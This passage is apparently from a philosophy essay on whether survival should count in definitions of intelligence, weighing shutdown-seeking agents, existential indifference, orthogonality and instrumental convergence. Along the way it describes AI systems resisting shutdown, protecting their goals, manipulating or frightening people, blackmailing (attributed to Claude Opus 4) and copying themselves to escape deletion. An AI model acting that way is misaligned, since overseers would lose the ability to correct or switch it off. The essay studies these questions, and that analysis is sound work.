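An agent that could shut down immediately would be useless, so its designers would put obstacles in its way. In one of Goldstein and Robinson's examples, the shutdown button is in a safe that the agent can open only by breaking a code, and people offer to open it in exchange for work. The agent works for them as long as it can't break the code. If it learns to hack, it will use this skill to open the safe and turn itself off, not to harm anyone. Its sudden shutdown would also alert people that it had gained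 a dangerous ability.

They think this goal also avoids a problem with other goals that look modest. An agent that wants at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it may keep counting them and making spares, using more and more resources. But an agent that has shut down can't keep checking. An agent with this goal is also unlikely to believe wrongly that it has succeeded, because if it is wondering whether it has shut down, it must still be on.

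A shutdown-seeking agent can still be dangerous. Once it prefers to be off, Thornley's First Theorem implies that it will try to get people to press the shutdown button, and it might do this by deceiving or frightening them. Goldstein and Robinson suggest responding to bad behaviour by shutting the agent down slowly, so that it has too little computing power to cause more trouble but doesn't get what it wants straight away. They add that if the agent did manipulate people into shutting it down, it would at least be off, and its designers could try again.

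This answer is reasonable if the agent is merely a nuisance, but less reassuring if the surest way for the agent to end itself would also kill many people. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge such cases, including an agent that regards every copy of itself as part of itself and so tries to destroy anything that might run a copy.

They also expect that the agent might resist people who tried to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. So an agent may protect its goals without protecting itself. Bostrom lists goal preservation and self-preservation as separate instrumental goals, and thinks that goal preservation may be more basic for software.

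The agent with the safe is awkward for a definition that measures intelligence by how long something lasts. It might run for years while the code is too hard for it. If it were better at breaking codes, it would run for less time and score lower.

### Building agents that don't mind

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, asks whether self-preservation is inevitable in capable systems or only a default that designers can replace. Mao thinks they can replace it, and proposes an agent that has no wish to end but places no extra value on continuing. To define this, Mao compares two states of the world, s and s′, that are alike except that the agent is on in one and off in the other. U is the agent's utility, and G measures how far its final goal has been achieved. The agent is existentially indifferent if, for every such pair:

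$$U(s) - U(s') = G(s) - G(s')$$

Suppose the agent's final goal is to preserve human knowledge, and it will achieve 90 points of this goal if it is on and 70 if it is off. If the agent is indifferent to its own existence, it values being on at exactly 20 points. If it valued being on at 25, the extra 5 would be for its own existence. If a successor would preserve just as much knowledge, an indifferent agent would place no value on being on.

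This definition is easier to meet than its name suggests. Omohundro's chess robot meets it because the robot's utility depends only on chess, yet the robot still has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. Mao's definition rules out survival as a final goal but not as an instrumental one. Mao accepts part of this, describing an indifferent AI that gladly hands over to a better successor but may resist a shutdown that would set back its goal.

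Mao therefore adds a rule that the agent must not treat its own existence as something it can plan to secure. Mao acknowledges that a capable agent might instead plan to secure "task continuity" or "resource availability", which could amount to securing its own existence. Nobody has shown how to write a rule that prevents this.

Mao also trained a small language model on 500 passages in which an AI accepts that it is impermanent. The model then talked less about its goals and its future when describing itself, and a measure of goal-related language fell from 0.95 to 0.71. But the measure also fell, to 0.82, when Mao trained the model on passages about wanting to persist, so part of the drop probably didn't depend on the passages' content. Mao doesn't claim to have made the model indifferent, and the study didn't test what the model would do if someone tried to switch it off.

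Problems with training, manipulation and loopholes are good reasons to doubt that either proposal would work. Including survival in the definition of intelligence doesn't add another. If somebody built the Friday agent, it would hand over its solution on Thursday and be off on Friday whether or not we called it intelligent. Similarly, even if we called a runner great only if she was still racing at forty, a woman of twenty-five could break the world record and retire the next day.

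To show that such agents are impossible, someone would have to argue that their abilities depend on a wish to survive, for example because nothing could learn to plan unless it was trying to stay alive. If that were true, it would be a discovery about learning, and it would count against orthogonality under a goal-achievement definition too, so we wouldn't need to redefine intelligence.

### Weak and strong orthogonality

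Competition might also limit which goals an intelligent agent can have. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish two versions of the thesis. Strong orthogonality is the claim that, in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Weak orthogonality is the claim that, for more or less any such combination, there are some environments where it is possible. They argue against the strong version.

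An agent can sometimes achieve its present goal better by visibly adopting a different one. Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips needs Alice's help and promises to reward her afterwards. Alice can see that once she has helped, rewarding her would only waste resources that could go into paperclips, so she refuses. If the AI rewrites its goals so that it would hate to break a promise, and lets her check that it has done so, she will help. The AI then ends up with more paperclips than if it had kept its original goal. A more intelligent agent will be better at finding such changes, so its final goals will depend partly on its intelligence.

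Miller and colleagues then imagine a world in which many AI systems with the same technology compete for scarce resources, make no agreement to limit the competition, and die if they fall even slightly behind. Each can gain a small advantage by caring a little less about paperclips and a little more about things that make it a trustworthy ally or a bad target for blackmail. The survivors end up with nearly the same goals, which are "optimized for survival". Miller and colleagues accept that orthogonality applies in full if one system is far more powerful than everything around it, because that system has no need to please or deter anyone.

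This is a better argument that intelligent agents will come to have survival-related goals, because it describes a mechanism and the conditions under which it would work. We can ask whether AI systems will face such fierce competition, and whether they would agree to limit it. Even in that world, the Friday agent would get everything it wanted if it could solve its problem before a rival destroyed it.

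A definition of intelligence that includes survival makes a broader claim with less support. It conflicts with both the weak and strong orthogonality theses, because under it the Friday agent does not count as highly intelligent in any environment where the agent can get what it wants, including a quiet office with no rivals and a clearly labelled off switch.

Weak orthogonality is easy to defend partly because it predicts little. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the claim that hostile goals are possible and then rely on a stronger claim, which makes hostile AI seem more likely than they have shown it to be. The Friday agent likewise shows only that a highly skilled agent can want to be off, not that anyone will build one.

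### Two senses of intelligence, and a third

Müller and Cannon argue that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses, and part of their argument concerns survival. They imagine a vastly improved program for playing the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect the program to realize that it can't win if it is off, and perhaps that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

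An ordinary Go program takes only the board into account. To recognize that an off switch matters, it would have to look beyond the board and work out what is relevant there. Müller and Cannon think that a system that can do this should also be able to evaluate whether winning is worth it. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

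If they are right, we can't assume that an agent clever enough to find an instrumental reason to survive will keep the goal that gave it that reason.

Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but would be too intelligent to believe it. It could also consider whether killing everyone would be bad, and might conclude that it would not be, if "bad" means winning fewer games. Even if it concluded that killing everyone would be bad in the sense of breaking the Ten Commandments, an agent that cares only about Go would have no reason to mind.

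Such an agent could also consider adopting a different final goal, but it would judge the change by its current goal and would usually find that changing would make it win fewer games. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as when a more powerful agent threatens it or offers it a good enough bargain.

The general in Müller and Cannon's example fits this reply quite well. She changes her mind about the battle because she still wants to win the war, so she has revised an instrumental goal, not a final one.

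Häggström accepts that the argument could still fail if what he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. It holds that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that any agent that knew them would be moved to act on them. He is sceptical but doesn't rule it out. He also describes a possibility between this and orthogonality, in which agents that reflect on their goals could settle on any of a limited number of goals.

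His reply deals with the charge of equivocation by giving "intelligence" one meaning throughout the argument. It leaves open whether the orthogonality thesis is true. But even if the Tall Order were correct, superintelligent agents wouldn't necessarily try to survive, since the true morality might require a machine to let people switch it off.

Adding survival to the definition would create a third sense of "intelligence" and make the original charge much harder to answer. The premise that superintelligent AI would be out of human control is easier to accept if "superintelligent" includes being extremely good at staying switched on. But under that definition, the other premise, the orthogonality thesis, is false for the Friday agent. Someone who used the survival-inclusive sense for the first premise and the goal-achievement sense for the second would be equivocating. Häggström's reply couldn't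 be used to defend that argument, because the reply works only if the meaning stays the same in both premises.

### No life, no wish to live

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also rejects orthogonality, but he concludes that today's language models have no drive to survive. He traces values to autopoiesis, the self-production of living things. Anything that interrupts this process for long kills the organism, so evolution gave organisms ways to reject dangerous actions before taking them. An animal that finds a berry bitter spits it out before it can be poisoned. Over time, evolution and culture added more such filters, including fear, curiosity and, in people, a sense of fairness.

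A language model produces answers for people but doesn't produce itself. If the electricity failed, it would stop and do nothing to restore the supply, which is the job of the data centre's staff. Users give it its goals, and developers select models for their usefulness. Heylighen therefore sees no reason why a model would want to survive or dominate anyone.

Heylighen's argument against orthogonality starts from the difficulty of working out what is relevant, which AI researchers call the frame problem. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game could go in about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, ways, far too many for any computer to check. Ordinary life has even more possibilities, so an intelligent agent needs values to direct its attention to the few that matter. Language models have absorbed such values from human writing along with their knowledge, and Heylighen thinks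 we can't separate the two. A model asked to design a very efficient paperclip factory wouldn't suggest using people as raw material, because nothing it had learned would make that a plausible next step.

He rejects instrumental convergence on similar grounds. He argues that an agent trying to remove every possible obstacle to its goal would have to deal with termites, sunspots, software bugs and every person alive, and could never finish working out how.

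Heylighen's own chess example counts against his argument. Chess programs beat the best human players without checking every possible game, because they have good ways to judge which positions are promising. These judgements serve only the goal of winning and don't depend on human ethics. An intelligent agent does need a sense of what matters for its goal, but that sense doesn't have to include human values. The agent also doesn't have to list every possible obstacle to notice that an engineer is about to unplug it.

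Heylighen is more convincing about language models, since they did learn from human writing. But that writing also includes stories about machines that refuse to be turned off, and he could fairly say that Claude Opus 4 was imitating a drive it didn't have when it resorted to blackmail. Even so, a model without a drive to survive may act to prevent its shutdown.

The same link between life and agency can support opposite conclusions about whether an AI would resist being switched off. Someone who thinks that only self-maintaining things are real agents could argue that a truly capable AI would have to maintain itself, and so would resist. Heylighen argues that language models don't maintain themselves, and so have no motive to resist. Both arguments rest on the premise that self-maintaining things try to keep themselves going, so the dispute is over which machines maintain themselves, or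 will in the future. To settle that, we have to look at how people build and run the machines.

Heylighen also differs from those who define intelligence to include survival, because he says that language models show remarkable intelligence even though they do nothing to keep themselves going. In his account, survival explains where values first came from, and the models' values come from humans. If he is right about the models, they are counterexamples to a definition of intelligence that includes survival.

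He doesn't think AI will always be harmless. He expects that if people selected AI agents for their ability to grow and copy themselves independently, the agents could evolve their own values and compete with us for things like electricity.

### Being able to survive without choosing to

The best way to repair the definition is to count only the ability to survive, whether or not an agent uses it. The definition is then compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because having an ability doesn't determine what an agent wants, just as being a strong swimmer doesn't make someone want to swim.

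Suppose that on Tuesday a careless technician starts to delete the Friday agent, and it moves itself to another machine so that it can finish its work. On Friday, with the problem solved, its operators offer to leave it running, and it switches itself off. Its escape on Tuesday showed that it is good at surviving, and on Friday it chose not to survive. The repaired definition can count it as highly intelligent on both days.

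This would not work if we measured the agent's propensity to survive, as some philosophers do for the fitness of organisms. On Friday morning, the agent is almost certain to be off by Monday, so its propensity to survive the weekend is close to zero. Its survival competence is still high, because that depends on what it could do if it had a reason to stay on.

Testers would therefore need to do more than record how long an agent lasts. They could give it a task that takes until the following Wednesday and see whether it was still running then. If the agent refused, or failed on purpose, they could test whether it could keep some other program running while an expert tried to delete it.

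An agent that follows Mao's rule is a harder case because it can't plan to secure its own existence, so it might be unable to protect itself even when its goal depended on surviving. The Friday agent could survive and chooses not to, whereas this agent never considers whether to survive. It therefore has less survival competence than an otherwise identical agent, and the repaired definition makes it less intelligent. This doesn't threaten orthogonality, because the rule restricts how the agent plans, not its final goal. But it would be odd for a safety measure to make a system count as less intelligent when it could still prove all the same theorems.

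We could avoid this by giving survival competence very little weight, or by not mentioning it separately, since a goal-achievement definition like Legg and Hutter's already counts it wherever an agent's reward depends on it.

However much weight we give to survival, how good an agent is at it affects how hard the agent would be to switch off if it resisted, but doesn't determine whether it would resist. Suppose a second agent is exactly as good at surviving as the Friday agent, but wants to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. On Friday night, the Friday agent will switch itself off, while the second agent will have a reason to keep running.
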